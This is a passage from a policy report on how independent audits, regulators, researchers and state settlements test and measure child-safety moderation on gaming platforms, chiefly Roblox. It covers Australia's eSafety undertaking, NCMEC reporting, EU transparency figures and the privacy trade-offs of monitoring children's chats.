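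The auditor needs access to the original logs, the live models and their thresholds, and the staff who run them. A spreadsheet the company has prepared is not enough. The auditor can check whether the logs are complete by creating events and looking for them. If the auditor's test accounts send 200 messages that the filter blocks, and only 190 appear in the log, about 5% of blocked messages are probably missing from the company's figures too.

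The people running moderation should not know which accounts belong to the auditor. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. A platform could distort an audit in a similar way without intending to cheat, for example if an employee put the test accounts on a list for careful handling.

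The auditor should choose the sample after the audit period ends, so that the company cannot prepare the cases the auditor will see. The auditor draws conversations, flags and accounts at random from the whole period, including accounts the company has since closed, and takes enough from each age group and language to report separate results for each.

Next the auditor tests the controls and repeats the company's most important measurements. Suppose the company's detector flagged 279 of the 300 grooming conversations in its test set, a recall of 93%. The auditor collects 300 other grooming conversations, partly from police cases, has its own specialists label them, and runs the live detector on them at the live threshold. The detector flags 240, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. This is below the 90% minimum, and the gap between the two results is much too large to be chance.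 The company's test set was probably too easy, or its labellers had overlooked the same subtle cases as the detector.

The auditor should publish the method, the margins of error and every failed criterion, leaving out only details that would identify a child or help an offender. The company should then get a deadline to fix the failures. After the deadline, the auditor should repeat each failed test and check other features that depend on the same rule. For example, if adults could reach children through a new group chat, they may also be able to reach them through game invitations.

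### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors can give two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of things other than financial accounts. In a limited assurance report, the auditor concludes that they have seen nothing to suggest that the company's statement is materially wrong. In a reasonable assurance report, the auditor concludes that the statement is correct in all material respects. Reasonable assurance requires considerably more testing, but it is still not a guarantee.

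Similar wording can rest on very different evidence. Suppose the imaginary platform claims to cut off contact within 10 minutes for at least 95% of correct grooming flags. One auditor might interview the moderators, check 30 flags and find none late. As many as 10% of all flags could still be late, twice what the limit allows. If about 3% were really late, an auditor would need to check around 280 flags to show with 95% confidence that the platform met the limit. ISAE 3000 does not prescribe these numbers and leaves the auditor to decide how much testing is enough, so readers need to see the sample sizes as well as the label.

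A high level of assurance is also of little use if the auditor only has to answer an easy question. Parents would learn less from reasonable assurance that a company has a child-safety policy than from limited assurance about how many children had been groomed by adults.

### How Australia tested Roblox's promises

An Australian industry standard that covers online games requires any service open to children under 16 to have tools that stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent, and to make their accounts private by default. In January 2025, staff at eSafety, the country's regulator, asked Roblox how it planned to comply, according to emails the regulator released under freedom of information law. Roblox demonstrated its product that April, sent a letter documenting its commitments in June, and flew staff in for a meeting in August. eSafety blacked out the letter and most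 of the discussion of Roblox's obligations before releasing the emails.

In September 2025 Roblox made nine commitments, to be met in Australia by the end of the year. eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming* describes about six of them:

- accounts for under-16s would be private by default
- adults could not contact under-16s without a parent's consent
- chat would stay off until the child had an age check
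- after the check, under-16s could not chat with adults
- parents could switch off chat for 13- to 15-year-olds
- adults and 13- to 15-year-olds could not use voice chat together

Roblox edited a draft of this announcement before its release, saying the changes were for factual accuracy. Letting a company correct mistakes is reasonable, but the regulator blacked out the edited draft, so the public cannot see what Roblox changed. Roblox also promised in the emails that from 1 January 2026 no adult anywhere in the world would be able to communicate with an Australian under 16 without parental consent.

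At the end of 2025 Roblox told Australia's regulator, eSafety, that it had delivered on its commitments. In February 2026 eSafety gave notice that it would test those commitments directly, and mentioned possible penalties of up to A$49.5 million (*Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*). That month the communications minister, Anika Wells, also met Roblox's chief executive, and the Australian Government later welcomed the company's plans for further limits on under-16s.

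Announcing a test in advance gives a company time to fix problems, so the test may make its safeguards look better than they usually are. Even so, the regulator's testers found four gaps, which eSafety listed in August:

- adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent
- adults and children could see and answer each other's posts in forums outside games, again without consent
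- anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections
- anyone could see a child's profile, including their avatar and interests, and the child had no way to hide it

The visible profiles matter because an adult who knows a child's friends and interests can more easily pose as someone the child would like.

All four gaps concern the promises to make children's accounts private and to stop unapproved contact from adults. Roblox may have understood those promises more narrowly than the regulator did. Its written answer in September 2025 addressed whether adults could "communicate" with children, and the company could argue that a connection request with no message is not communication. But the Australian standard uses the word "contact", and an unanswered request is at least an attempt at contact. Agreeing on test cases in September, such as "an adult's connection request must not reach a child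 aged 12", would have avoided the problem.

The regulator's announcement does not give the number of test accounts, the number of attempts or the dates. One successful request proves that a gap exists, but confirming that Roblox has closed it will take many more attempts, from accounts of different ages and on every kind of device.

### The undertaking of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the regulator announced that it had accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from Roblox, a set of promises that a court can order the company to keep. The undertaking lasts three years, according to *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia* (Sinha, 2026). Undertakings are a middle option for the regulator. *Social media minimum age restrictions*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz to the related ban on social media for under-16s, lists enforcement tools ranging from notifications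 to injunctions and civil penalties.

Roblox promised to stop adults from contacting children they don't know unless a parent consents, make children's accounts private by default, and tell users what happened to their complaints. It also agreed to hire an independent auditor to assess how well its safety measures, including its age checks, work. This was the first outside audit required under Australia's Online Safety Act. The regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, said that Roblox "cannot mark their own homework", Reuters reported. Roblox had three months to make the changes, and the regulator can ask the Federal Court for an order if the company breaks the undertaking.

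Roblox believes it was already complying with the law. Its spokesman said the company had kept the promises it made to the regulator the previous year, and pointed to its new accounts for under-16s, according to Rintoul, in *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety*. Wells said Roblox had "talked a big game" and now had to deliver. By accepting the undertaking, the regulator obtained binding promises without having to prove a breach, but no court has ruled on what the standard means or whether Roblox met it.

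The regulator's announcement refers to Roblox "engaging" the auditor, which suggests that the company chooses and pays the firm. It does not specify whether the regulator must approve the choice, which criteria the auditor will use, or whether the findings will be public. Sinha's report refers to "audits", so there may be more than one over the three years. If Roblox can choose the auditor without approval and keep the findings private, parents will have little more information than they had before.

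The three months ended around 20 November 2026. As of early December, neither the regulator nor Roblox appears to have named the auditor or announced whether the company met the deadline. An audit of effectiveness could reasonably take longer, since the new settings have to run for some time before anyone can measure their results. But the privacy settings and contact rules are simple enough for the regulator to retest within days, and the results would be useful to see.

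Even a good audit may not measure grooming itself. About 1.7 million Australian children use Roblox, according to research the regulator cited. A survey as large as the imaginary platform needed, about 230,000 children, would have to include about one in seven of them. The auditor could more realistically measure how many children had received an unwanted approach from an adult, which is much more common than grooming.

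The undertaking applies only to Roblox. In April 2026, eSafety also sent compulsory questions to the companies behind Fortnite, Minecraft and the game store Steam. The answers showed Fortnite and Minecraft relied on ages users typed in themselves, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). Users who claimed to be adults could enter all-ages chatrooms and, in Minecraft, unmoderated servers that other people run. None of the three companies has agreed to an audit like the one Roblox faces.

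The Queenslander also reported that Roblox had made changes in response to the undertaking, but Inman Grant said the regulator would "have to see what they actually deliver in the coming months".

### Audit powers in Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can inspect a company without its agreement. It can demand information, require the company to run a test while Ofcom watches remotely, and enter business premises in Britain. It can also order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves and the company pays. The maximum fine for obstructing Ofcom is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

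A skilled person could, for example, measure how often Roblox's face check places adults among children. In its exchange with Roblox in spring 2026, Ofcom instead published the company's own description of its safeguards. The power's main weakness is that Ofcom decides when to use it and has no general duty to publish the skilled person's report.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires "very large" online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These are platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. The audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, cannot serve for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. It must provide reasonable assurance and give an overall opinion of "positive",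 "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

| | Australia: Roblox undertaking | Britain: skilled person's report | EU: yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Roblox only | Any regulated service Ofcom selects | Designated very large platforms |
| Who chooses the auditor | Apparently Roblox | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | The platform, within independence rules |
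| Who pays | Apparently Roblox | The company | The platform |
| Frequency | Not announced | When Ofcom requires it | At least once a year |
| Publication | Not announced | No general duty | Required, with confidential parts removed |

The EU system is the most predictable and open, but it lets the platform choose its auditor. The audits test whether the platform has met its legal duties, which include taking effective measures against serious risks to children, so an auditor has to form some view of whether safeguards work. But the Act sets no limit on the rate of grooming, and a platform could receive a positive opinion without anyone having measured that rate.

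No gaming platform was on the Commission's list of very large platforms in early 2026, so the yearly audit duty did not apply to Roblox, Fortnite or Minecraft. Roblox seems the most likely to reach the threshold. About 60% of Fortnite's 75 million monthly users would have to be in the EU for it to qualify. A Minecraft community server would fall far below the threshold because the Act counts each service separately. A designated platform's duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the first audit can take another year, so a platform designated in December 2026 might not complete one until April 2028.

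Smaller platforms still have a general duty under the Act to keep children safe, and national regulators enforce it. The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, opened an investigation into Roblox in January 2026.

### Revealing Reality's test accounts

Researchers can test a platform without legal powers by creating accounts and recording what they encounter. Revealing Reality, a British research company, published an investigation of Roblox in April 2025 and repeated it that summer. In April, its researchers found that adults and children could mix freely with few safeguards. An account registered to a 10-year-old could enter highly suggestive settings, with private bedrooms and avatars in fetish-style clothing, and the researchers had little difficulty finding these places.

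The repeat visit took place on 4 August and from 25 August to 5 September 2025. For *Four months on* (2025), Revealing Reality made new accounts for a 5-year-old, a 13-year-old and an 18-year-old, and compared what the older two could do before and after verifying a phone number or, for the 18-year-old, an identity document. The researchers watched and sometimes followed other players but never started a conversation with them. They tested contact between an adult and a child using two of their own accounts.

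The testers found clear improvements. In April, the child accounts had come across sexual games almost immediately. These games were now much harder to find, and Roblox had closed several of them to anyone under 17. A role-play game that the 10-year-old's account had entered seemed to be gone. Text filtering looked stricter, and players in ordinary games apparently could no longer lock others in a room.

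Anyone could still open an account with a false age. Adults could talk by voice with 13-year-olds who had verified a phone number, including in parts of a game where no other player was likely to hear them. The team managed to exchange contact details between its adult and child accounts by both text and voice. Only some games marked verified adults with a visible label. The team also encountered racial slurs and sexual behaviour while using the child account.

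These findings are good evidence that particular gaps existed in summer 2025. Several findings are now out of date, because Roblox has since introduced compulsory age checks for chat and removed voice chat between adults and 13-year-olds. The study also could not measure how common the problems were. The researchers chose which games to visit, used only a few accounts, and did not report how many sessions they ran or in how many they found problems. The summer team also had no account for a 10-year-old, as the April team did, so the repeat visit did not cover the same ages.

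A larger version could measure change. Suppose testers ran 60 one-hour sessions on child accounts, in games chosen at random in proportion to playing time, and found sexual content in 12 of them, then found it in 5 of 60 four months later. The share would have fallen from 20% to about 8%, but the margin of error on that drop is about 12 points, so chance could explain it. With 240 sessions in each round, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same drop would be convincing.

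### When test accounts are acceptable

Test accounts involve deception. Other players do not know that the apparent ten-year-old is a researcher, and real children may say private things while the researcher is recording. The deception is usually justified, because a platform that knew about the test could change what the tester saw, and children benefit greatly when outsiders find gaps in moderation early. But the tester should collect as little information as possible about real players and remove their names.

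When a test requires an adult to contact a child, adult staff should control both accounts, as Revealing Reality's staff did. A tester on a child's account should not start conversations, flirt, offer to meet or encourage a stranger to say more. If someone sends a sexual message anyway, the tester should save it, stop replying and report it to the police and the platform. An ethics board should approve these rules in advance. Testers also need support, because some of what they see will be disturbing.

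If a tester finds a real child in danger, reporting the danger takes priority over keeping the test secret. The same applies to security gaps. Testers should tell the company privately how they got past a safeguard. Until the company has had time to fix the problem, they should publish only the fact that they got past it.

### Private stings and Roblox's ban on Schlep

A sting goes further than a test because it aims to identify and catch an offender. Schlep, a YouTuber from Texas, ran stings on Roblox with a team that used decoy accounts to pose as children. Adults sent the decoys explicit messages and agreed to meet them, and the team passed the evidence to police. Schlep's videos documented six arrests, one of which did not lead to charges.

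On 9 August 2025 Roblox closed all of Schlep's accounts and sent him a letter threatening legal action if he continued. The company had recently banned what it called vigilante groups, arguing that they posed as children, moved users to other services for sexual conversations and made such behaviour seem normal on Roblox. It also said that Schlep should have used official reporting channels, and cited police officers, lawyers and academics who warned that private stings could interfere with investigations and weaken prosecutions.

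Schlep rejects the word "vigilante" and says his team let suspects send incriminating messages without prompting. He says that a well-known Roblox developer groomed him on the platform when he was a child, and that Roblox took no action after his mother reported it. He says he turned to stings because he had stopped trusting the company's reporting system. Many players and creators took his side, and Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, started a petition calling on Roblox to do more to protect children. In September 2025 Roblox's chief executive said he would welcome Schlep's help, but Schlep dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt. Schlep testified to the US Senate in November 2026.

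Roblox's objections to amateur stings are mostly sound. An amateur can accuse the wrong person, alert a suspect who is also abusing a real child, or collect evidence that a court will reject. Filming arrests for an audience also rewards dramatic cases over careful ones. Police can run undercover operations with training, legal authority and accountability for mistakes.

Yet the arrests exposed failures. In one case, a 21-year-old man communicated with a decoy for two months before police arrested him. If some of that contact took place on Roblox, the company should be able to establish whether and when its systems flagged him. The arrests cannot show how common grooming is, because nobody has published how many decoys the team used, how long they were online or how many adults behaved properly towards them.

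Banning everyone who pretends to be a child would also stop legitimate tests, including Revealing Reality's. Roblox could avoid this by publishing terms for outside testers, as software companies do for people who look for security flaws. It could promise not to ban or sue testers who get ethics approval, avoid sexual conversation and report any gaps they find by a set deadline. Revealing Reality's tests would probably qualify with few changes, but Schlep's stings would not.

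## What platforms must report, and what the reports show

Few outsiders have audited a gaming platform, so most public evidence about moderation comes from the companies' own reports. Companies report suspected crimes to the authorities, answer regulators' questions in reports that the public sees only if the regulator publishes them, and publish moderation statistics in transparency reports. Crime reports are meant to help investigators find a particular child or offender, but companies and their critics both cite the total number of these reports as a measure of safety.

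### Who must report what

| Place | Who reports, and what | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Online services: apparent child sexual abuse material, online enticement and child sex trafficking | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) | As soon as reasonably possible after learning of it | $850,000 for a large service's first offence, $1 million for a repeat |
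| UK | Services where users share content: child sexual exploitation they have not already reported elsewhere | National Crime Agency | Set by regulations | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK | Regulated services: information that Ofcom demands | Ofcom | By the deadline in the notice | The same |
| EU | Hosting services: suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Police or courts | Promptly | 6% of worldwide turnover |
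| EU | All but small companies: moderation statistics | The public | Yearly, or twice a year for very large platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia | Hosting services: child abuse material | Australian Federal Police | Within a reasonable time | A criminal fine |
| Australia | Services that receive a transparency notice: answers about their safeguards | eSafety | By the deadline in the notice | A$825,000 a day |

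The American, European and Australian duties are in force. The start date and details of Britain's duty to report crimes depend on separate regulations. That duty would probably add little for Roblox, because a company that already reports the same material to a foreign body such as NCMEC does not have to report it again. Ofcom can require yearly transparency reports, but only from services on its register of larger platforms. No general US federal law requires gaming platforms to publish moderation statistics.

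### The American duty to report crimes

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires companies to report an apparent crime once they have "actual knowledge" of it. If a crime seems only planned or imminent, they may report it but do not have to.

Until Congress's *REPORT Act* became law on 7 May 2024, the reporting duty mainly covered images and videos of abuse. The act added child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means using the internet to persuade a child into sexual activity. It also made companies keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. The wider duty matters a lot for Roblox, where users cannot send images in chat and much of the abuse therefore takes place in words.

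A company can comply with this law and still find very little abuse. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* explains that companies do not have to monitor or scan what users send, and that the fines apply only if they knowingly fail to report. Shehan (2026), who represented NCMEC at a Senate hearing in March, pointed out that the law does not require companies to detect abuse, remove it or supply substantive information about it. More than 2,000 companies have registered to file reports, but only a little over 300 filed any in 2025, and five companies filed more than three-quarters of that year's reports.

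Much grooming also falls below the legal threshold, so the best time to protect the child can come before the company has anything to report.

### From a flagged conversation to an investigator

Suppose Sentinel, Roblox's grooming detector, flags an adult who has asked a 12-year-old for a sexual photo. An analyst reads the conversation and confirms what happened. Roblox then sends NCMEC the chat log and the account details, including email addresses and phone numbers, and whether the user has verified them.

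The report should also help police locate the offender. An IP address identifies an internet connection, but providers often let many customers share one address. A port number helps the provider tell which customer was using the address. In April 2026 Roblox told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had only recently begun collecting port numbers and had started including them in its reports that month.

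NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on. It classes a report as "informational" if it doesn't, or if many people have already reported the same image. Staff then try to work out where the crime happened. American cases usually go to a regional task force on internet crimes against children, and others go to police abroad. An investigator can ask the internet provider for the customer's name and get a warrant for the rest of the conversation.

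NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and 77% of them concerned users outside the United States. It marked more than 53,000 as urgent, or about one in 400. More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked enough information to show where the offence occurred. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, about 2 million more than the total it received, possibly because it counted some reports in both groups. It did not publish how many reports led to an arrest or to police finding a child.

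Small details in a report can slow an investigation. When Roblox's staff reviewed old reports with NCMEC in April 2026, they found that some children listed as victims had only been present in the chat. Police could also miss important context because it was in a "notes" field at the end. Roblox discussed moving that field to the top and using a standard format for chat logs.

### What the number of reports can show

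Hawley and Durbin (2026) state that Roblox sent 65,381 reports to NCMEC in 2025, up from 24,522 in 2024. Roblox (2025) calculated that it sent 0.12% of all reports NCMEC received in 2024. Its share rose to about 0.3% in 2025. Discord sent nearly 490,000 reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The committee's inquiry covered eight companies, but not Epic Games or Microsoft.

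Discord sends more reports than Roblox partly because its users can send images, which software can match against known abuse material, and because offenders who meet children on Roblox often move them to Discord. The sevenfold difference in reports therefore doesn't mean that Discord is seven times as dangerous. The table shows how three imaginary platforms could each send 10,000 reports, one per suspected case.

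| Platform | Real cases | Correct reports | False reports | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 11,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| More harm | 60,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 50,500 |
| Poor filtering | 1,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 500 |

Amazon's AI division is an example of poor filtering. It sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning data for training AI models. Human reviewers found that 99.6% were false alarms and only 4,376 were confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

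A change in the law can also raise the number of reports. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, mainly because the REPORT Act had made them compulsory. The Act also covers enticement, so it probably increased Roblox's total too.

Roblox attributes its own increase to better systems, according to PC Gamer's *US Senate launches investigation into Roblox* (2026). That is plausible, because 2025 was Sentinel's first full year of operation. Daily users also grew by roughly half, too little to explain a 167% rise. But harm may have increased as well. Police in England and Wales recorded more than 660 reports involving Roblox in 2025, up 87% in a year, according to STV News' *‘It’s where predators get children’*. These figures are not fully independent,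 because some British cases begin with a report that an American company sent to NCMEC. Publicity about Roblox may also have prompted more families to come forward.

### How useful the reports are to police

NCMEC had two main complaints about Roblox's reports in 2025. The reports often did not make clear which child was the victim, and few concerned sadistic online exploitation, the category that includes the 764 network. NCMEC called Roblox a primary place where such offenders meet and recruit children. It wrote that Roblox sent "an extremely low ratio" of these reports compared with the number the public sent about Roblox.

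Roblox denied that its reports had significant quality problems. It also objected, fairly, that NCMEC had given it only the number of public reports, without usernames, so it could not look up the cases. With the usernames, Roblox could check how many of these offenders its systems had already flagged and roughly estimate its recall for one of the worst harms on the platform. In May, Roblox told Grassley that NCMEC was working on a way to share the usernames and had agreed to provide a list of keywords.

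Discord left out location or account details for people in the chat logs it reported, and often sent adult or violent material unrelated to children. Only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location information. Police could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on.

By August 2026 NCMEC considered all eight companies significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Roblox had given its staff more training, and was identifying victims more clearly and giving police more context. NCMEC is well placed to judge, but the committee's summary gives no before-and-after figures for Roblox, such as the share of its reports that police could act on.

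### Roblox's report for the European Union

Roblox's most detailed public figures on moderation are in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), dated 27 February. Maynard, who describes managing the report's production, explains in *Roblox's EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report (2025) Is Live* that Roblox reports once a year because the EU has not designated it a very large platform. Roblox also publishes a separate EU report on terrorist content.

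| What Roblox counted in 2025 | Total | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from national authorities | 44 for information, none to remove content | Requests from outside the EU |
| Users' notices of illegal content | 409,852, including 77,011 on protection of minors | How many were correct |
| Notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU countries accredit | 62 | How many were correct |
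| Actions on Roblox's own initiative | 2,563,531, including 3,417 on protection of minors | Actions that followed a user's report, and harm that Roblox missed |
| Actions taken only by automated means | 1,813,995, or 71% of the row above | How many were wrong |
| Appeals | 3,130,004, of which 13% succeeded at least partly | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| Disputes taken to an outside body | 247 | Disputes that users gave up on |

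Roblox took 3,417 child-protection actions on its own initiative, or 0.13% of the total, and permanently closed only one account in this category. It recorded 34 actions for self-harm. These figures are not a full count of the groomers Roblox found in the EU that year, because the table excludes anything a user reported, and 45% of the actions fall under "other violation of terms and conditions", including more than 105,000 closed accounts. Some of those account holders may have been grooming children, but the categories are too broad to tell.

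For every kind of violation, the column for cases that Roblox detected only by automated means is also identical to the column for cases in which it removed content. Taken literally, this suggests that software alone found everything Roblox removed and that people helped find every user it suspended. But the same document describes a voice system that detects violations and suspends users in real time, so one column may just repeat the other.

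The description of that voice system is also confusing, because the EU report describes Roblox converting speech to text and then classifying the text, while the company's technical posts describe a model that works directly on the audio.

The median time for handling a notice was under an hour, and a person took part in every case. That is fast, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest half took. The median for trusted flaggers' notices about minors was 26 hours, although there were only two such notices.

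EU law requires companies to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Roblox's written report gives no such rate and refers readers to a separate spreadsheet for the comprehensive data. The closest substitute in the report is the outcome of appeals. Users won at least partly in 32% of appeals over removed content and 11% of those over suspended or closed accounts. Across all platforms, users have won about 30% of appeals since the law took effect, according to the European Commission. Roblox's overall rate of 13% could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that it is less willing to admit them, or that its young users appeal more often when they have a weak case.

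The appeals figures also show how much the table of actions omits. Users made about 2.76 million appeals over suspended or closed accounts, but the table lists only about 600,000 such penalties. Some people may have appealed more than once, and some appeals may concern earlier penalties, but most of the difference probably comes from penalties that followed a user's report, which the table does not count.

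The report also doesn't say how many children in the EU use Roblox, how many messages they send or how many hours they play, so these totals can't be turned into rates. If the EU accounted for only 5% of Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages, people there would send about 111 billion a year, and Roblox's 2.6 million actions would be about one for every 43,000 messages. University researchers found text masked in about 4% of messages in four popular games, so the report evidently does not count most of what the chat filter blocks.

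Some other games companies publish a little more. Xbox, Microsoft's gaming service, moderated 14.8 billion pieces of content in 2025 and found violations in 2.5% of them, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Publishing the total makes it possible to calculate a violation rate, though that rate includes only the violations that Xbox found. Unity, which makes software for building games, reports on its *Digital Services Act* page that its automated moderation is 93.10% accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure of grooming detection because grooming is rare. If 100 of 10 million conversations were grooming, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

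### The settlements with Alabama, Nevada and West Virginia

Three American states settled with Roblox in 2026. The company denied wrongdoing in the Alabama and Nevada agreements. Both require age checks for chat and limits on contact between adults and under-16s, and forbid Roblox from encrypting children's chats.

| | Alabama | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 21 April 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Length | 4 years | 6 years |
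| Main payments | $12.2 million | $10 million, plus $2.5 million for a safety campaign and a police liaison |
| Yearly report to the state | Safety issues and efforts to improve | Compliance, including how well the age checks perform |
| Yearly public report | Moderation statistics | Moderation statistics, including appeals |
| Independent check | None | After years 1, 3 and 5 |
| Measure of residual harm | None | None |

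The Alabama Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* requires Roblox to send the state two reports by 1 February each year. The first reports should arrive by that date in 2027. One describes the safety issues Roblox has identified and what it did about them in the previous calendar year. The other is a public transparency report with statistics on penalties for users and game developers. Roblox could meet both requirements without estimating how many children came to harm.

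Roblox must pay Alabama $5 million for a material breach in the first year, $3.5 million in the second, $2 million in the third and $1 million in the fourth. The state must first notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem. These sums are small for a company with billions of dollars in yearly revenue, and the penalty is lowest in the fourth year, when the state has relied on the company's promises the longest.

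Alabama's agreement also has a clause that lets the state claim better terms Roblox later gives another state, if they protect children materially more. But the clause applies only to a "subsequent agreement", and Nevada signed six days before Alabama, so Alabama has no automatic right to the independent checks Nevada obtained. The clause covers only settlements of "pre-litigation claims", so it might not apply if Roblox settled with a state that had already sued, such as Nebraska. Roblox promised to give Alabama's children regular warnings about strangers, and Nevada could try to claim these under a similar clause in its own agreement.

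Nevada's agreement is stronger on verification. Under the Nevada Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2026), Roblox must hire an independent assessor approved by the attorney general. The assessor checks whether Roblox has put the promised safeguards in place and kept them running, and must not rely only on managers' claims. The first assessment is due around June 2027. An executive must also certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that Roblox has complied.

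These terms are good for showing that safeguards exist and operate, but they do not require anyone to find out whether fewer children come to harm. The agreement does not require Roblox or the state to publish the assessments. Roblox promised that its face check would be "no less accurate or reliable than it is currently", but the agreement does not record the current accuracy. Roblox must regularly test how well its chat filter works for children, but it does not have to publish the results.

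Nevada applies a stricter standard to the groups that receive grants from the settlement money. They must set measurable goals, evaluate the outcomes and report them to the attorney general, who can end the funding if they make too little progress. The state also agreed to return or destroy the documents Roblox had provided within 30 days, though it can keep its own lawyers' work. Losing those documents could make it harder to compare Roblox's later results with its earlier ones.

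The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Reaches $11 Million Settlement with Roblox* announces a settlement worth about $11 million, with mandatory age checks, limits on chat between adults and children, safer default settings, and training for families and police. State AG Report's *Alabama, Nevada, and West Virginia Strike Separate Child-Safety Deals With Roblox* mentions no independent assessor for West Virginia, but it also omits Nevada's, so West Virginia may have one too.

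### What regulators and senators have demanded

Regulators can ask for information that companies would not choose to publish. In April 2026 eSafety sent transparency notices to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam, asking how they identify, prevent and respond to grooming, sexual extortion, radicalisation, cyberbullying and online hate, and how many staff work on these problems. The companies have to answer, and eSafety publishes reports based on their answers.

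Epic Games and Microsoft publish little about child safety on Fortnite and Minecraft, so the answers revealing that both games rely on the ages users type in were valuable. But even complete answers to these questions would mostly describe safeguards, not how much grooming those safeguards miss.

Britain has relied partly on platforms' promises. In May, Ofcom (2026) announced that five services would notify it whenever they updated their risk assessments before making significant changes. Its footnote lists six, including Roblox, and adds that TikTok would do so only "where required". Roblox had promised only to "endeavour" to notify Ofcom. Advance notice could help Ofcom question a new chat feature before children use it, but Ofcom would need figures from after the launch to check whether the assessment had predicted the risks correctly.

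In the United States, Senators Hawley and Durbin gave Roblox until 31 August 2026 to answer 12 questions and hand over 17 sets of documents. They asked what share of reported child-abuse allegations a person had investigated, and what share of the reported accounts Roblox had banned. They also asked how quickly banned offenders return with new accounts, how much Roblox has spent on safety each year since 2018, and why its age checks do not cover chat tools that game developers build themselves. The last question may be the most important, because these tools could let adults and children get around the age rules.

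The share of allegations that a person investigated would be especially useful, because it would show whether Roblox has enough staff to deal with the reports it receives. The share of accounts it banned would be harder to interpret, as some reports are mistaken or malicious. In their 12 questions, the senators did not ask for the recall of Roblox's detectors or an estimate of unreported abuse. The letter sets no penalty for failing to answer, although a Senate committee can issue a subpoena, and it does not commit the senators to publishing what they receive.

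### A model report

Each quarter, a platform could publish a single table with the information readers need to judge residual harm. The figures below are invented to show the format.

| Line | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Children at risk | Children who used chat | 10 million |
| Residual harm | Children groomed by someone they met on the platform, per 100,000, from an independent survey | 36, ±8 |
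| Harm missed in chat | Harmful conversations per million unflagged ones, from a random sample | 100, ±23, from 119,000 reviewed |
| Recall | Share of grooming conversations flagged at the live threshold, in a test set the company did not choose | 80%, ±4.5 points |
| Timely detection | Share of offenders in police cases whom the platform flagged before the first sexual request or off-platform move, leaving out cases that began with its own report | 33%, ±8 points |
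| False alarms | Share of grooming flags that reviewers judged harmless | 54% |
| Crime reports | Number sent, and share that police could act on | 11,000, of which 85% |
| Changes | New definitions, thresholds, features or laws since the last report | Higher threshold for crime reports from May |

The platform should repeat the table for each age group, for girls and boys, and for each main language, and name whoever checked each figure. It should also keep the same definitions from quarter to quarter, or publish results under both the old and new definitions when it changes them.

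Readers should start with residual harm and use the other lines to check it. If residual harm fell while crime reports rose, the platform had probably become better at finding offenders. If crime reports fell after the platform raised its threshold, the drop would be reassuring only if the survey also showed less harm.

Roblox could report the number of children who chat, the number of false alarms and the number of crime reports from its own records. The other figures need outside reviewers, police cooperation or a large survey. Microsoft could not report the chat figures for Minecraft's community servers, but it could pay for an independent survey of the children who play on them.

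## Watching children's conversations and protecting their privacy

Software or people have to read what children write in order to detect grooming in their conversations or measure how much a detector misses. Nearly all of those conversations are harmless, and some are very private. A platform therefore has to show both that its monitoring works and that it is worth the intrusion.

### What Roblox collects and who sees it

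| Data | Who sees it | Retention | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Software, and analysts after a flag or report | No published period | Secrets, friendships, a child's school |
| Voice chat | Software, and moderators who label clips | No published period | A child's voice and what they said |
| Behaviour and device identifiers | Software and safety staff | Some identifiers for up to two years after the user deletes the account | Habits, and links between accounts |
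| Face image for age estimation | Persona, the outside supplier | Until the check is complete | A child's face |
| Identity document and face scan | Persona | Up to 30 days for the scan, unless the law requires longer | Name, birth date, document number |
| Review records | Analysts, and in serious cases NCMEC and the police | A year for material reported under US law | A victim's identity, or an accusation against a named person |

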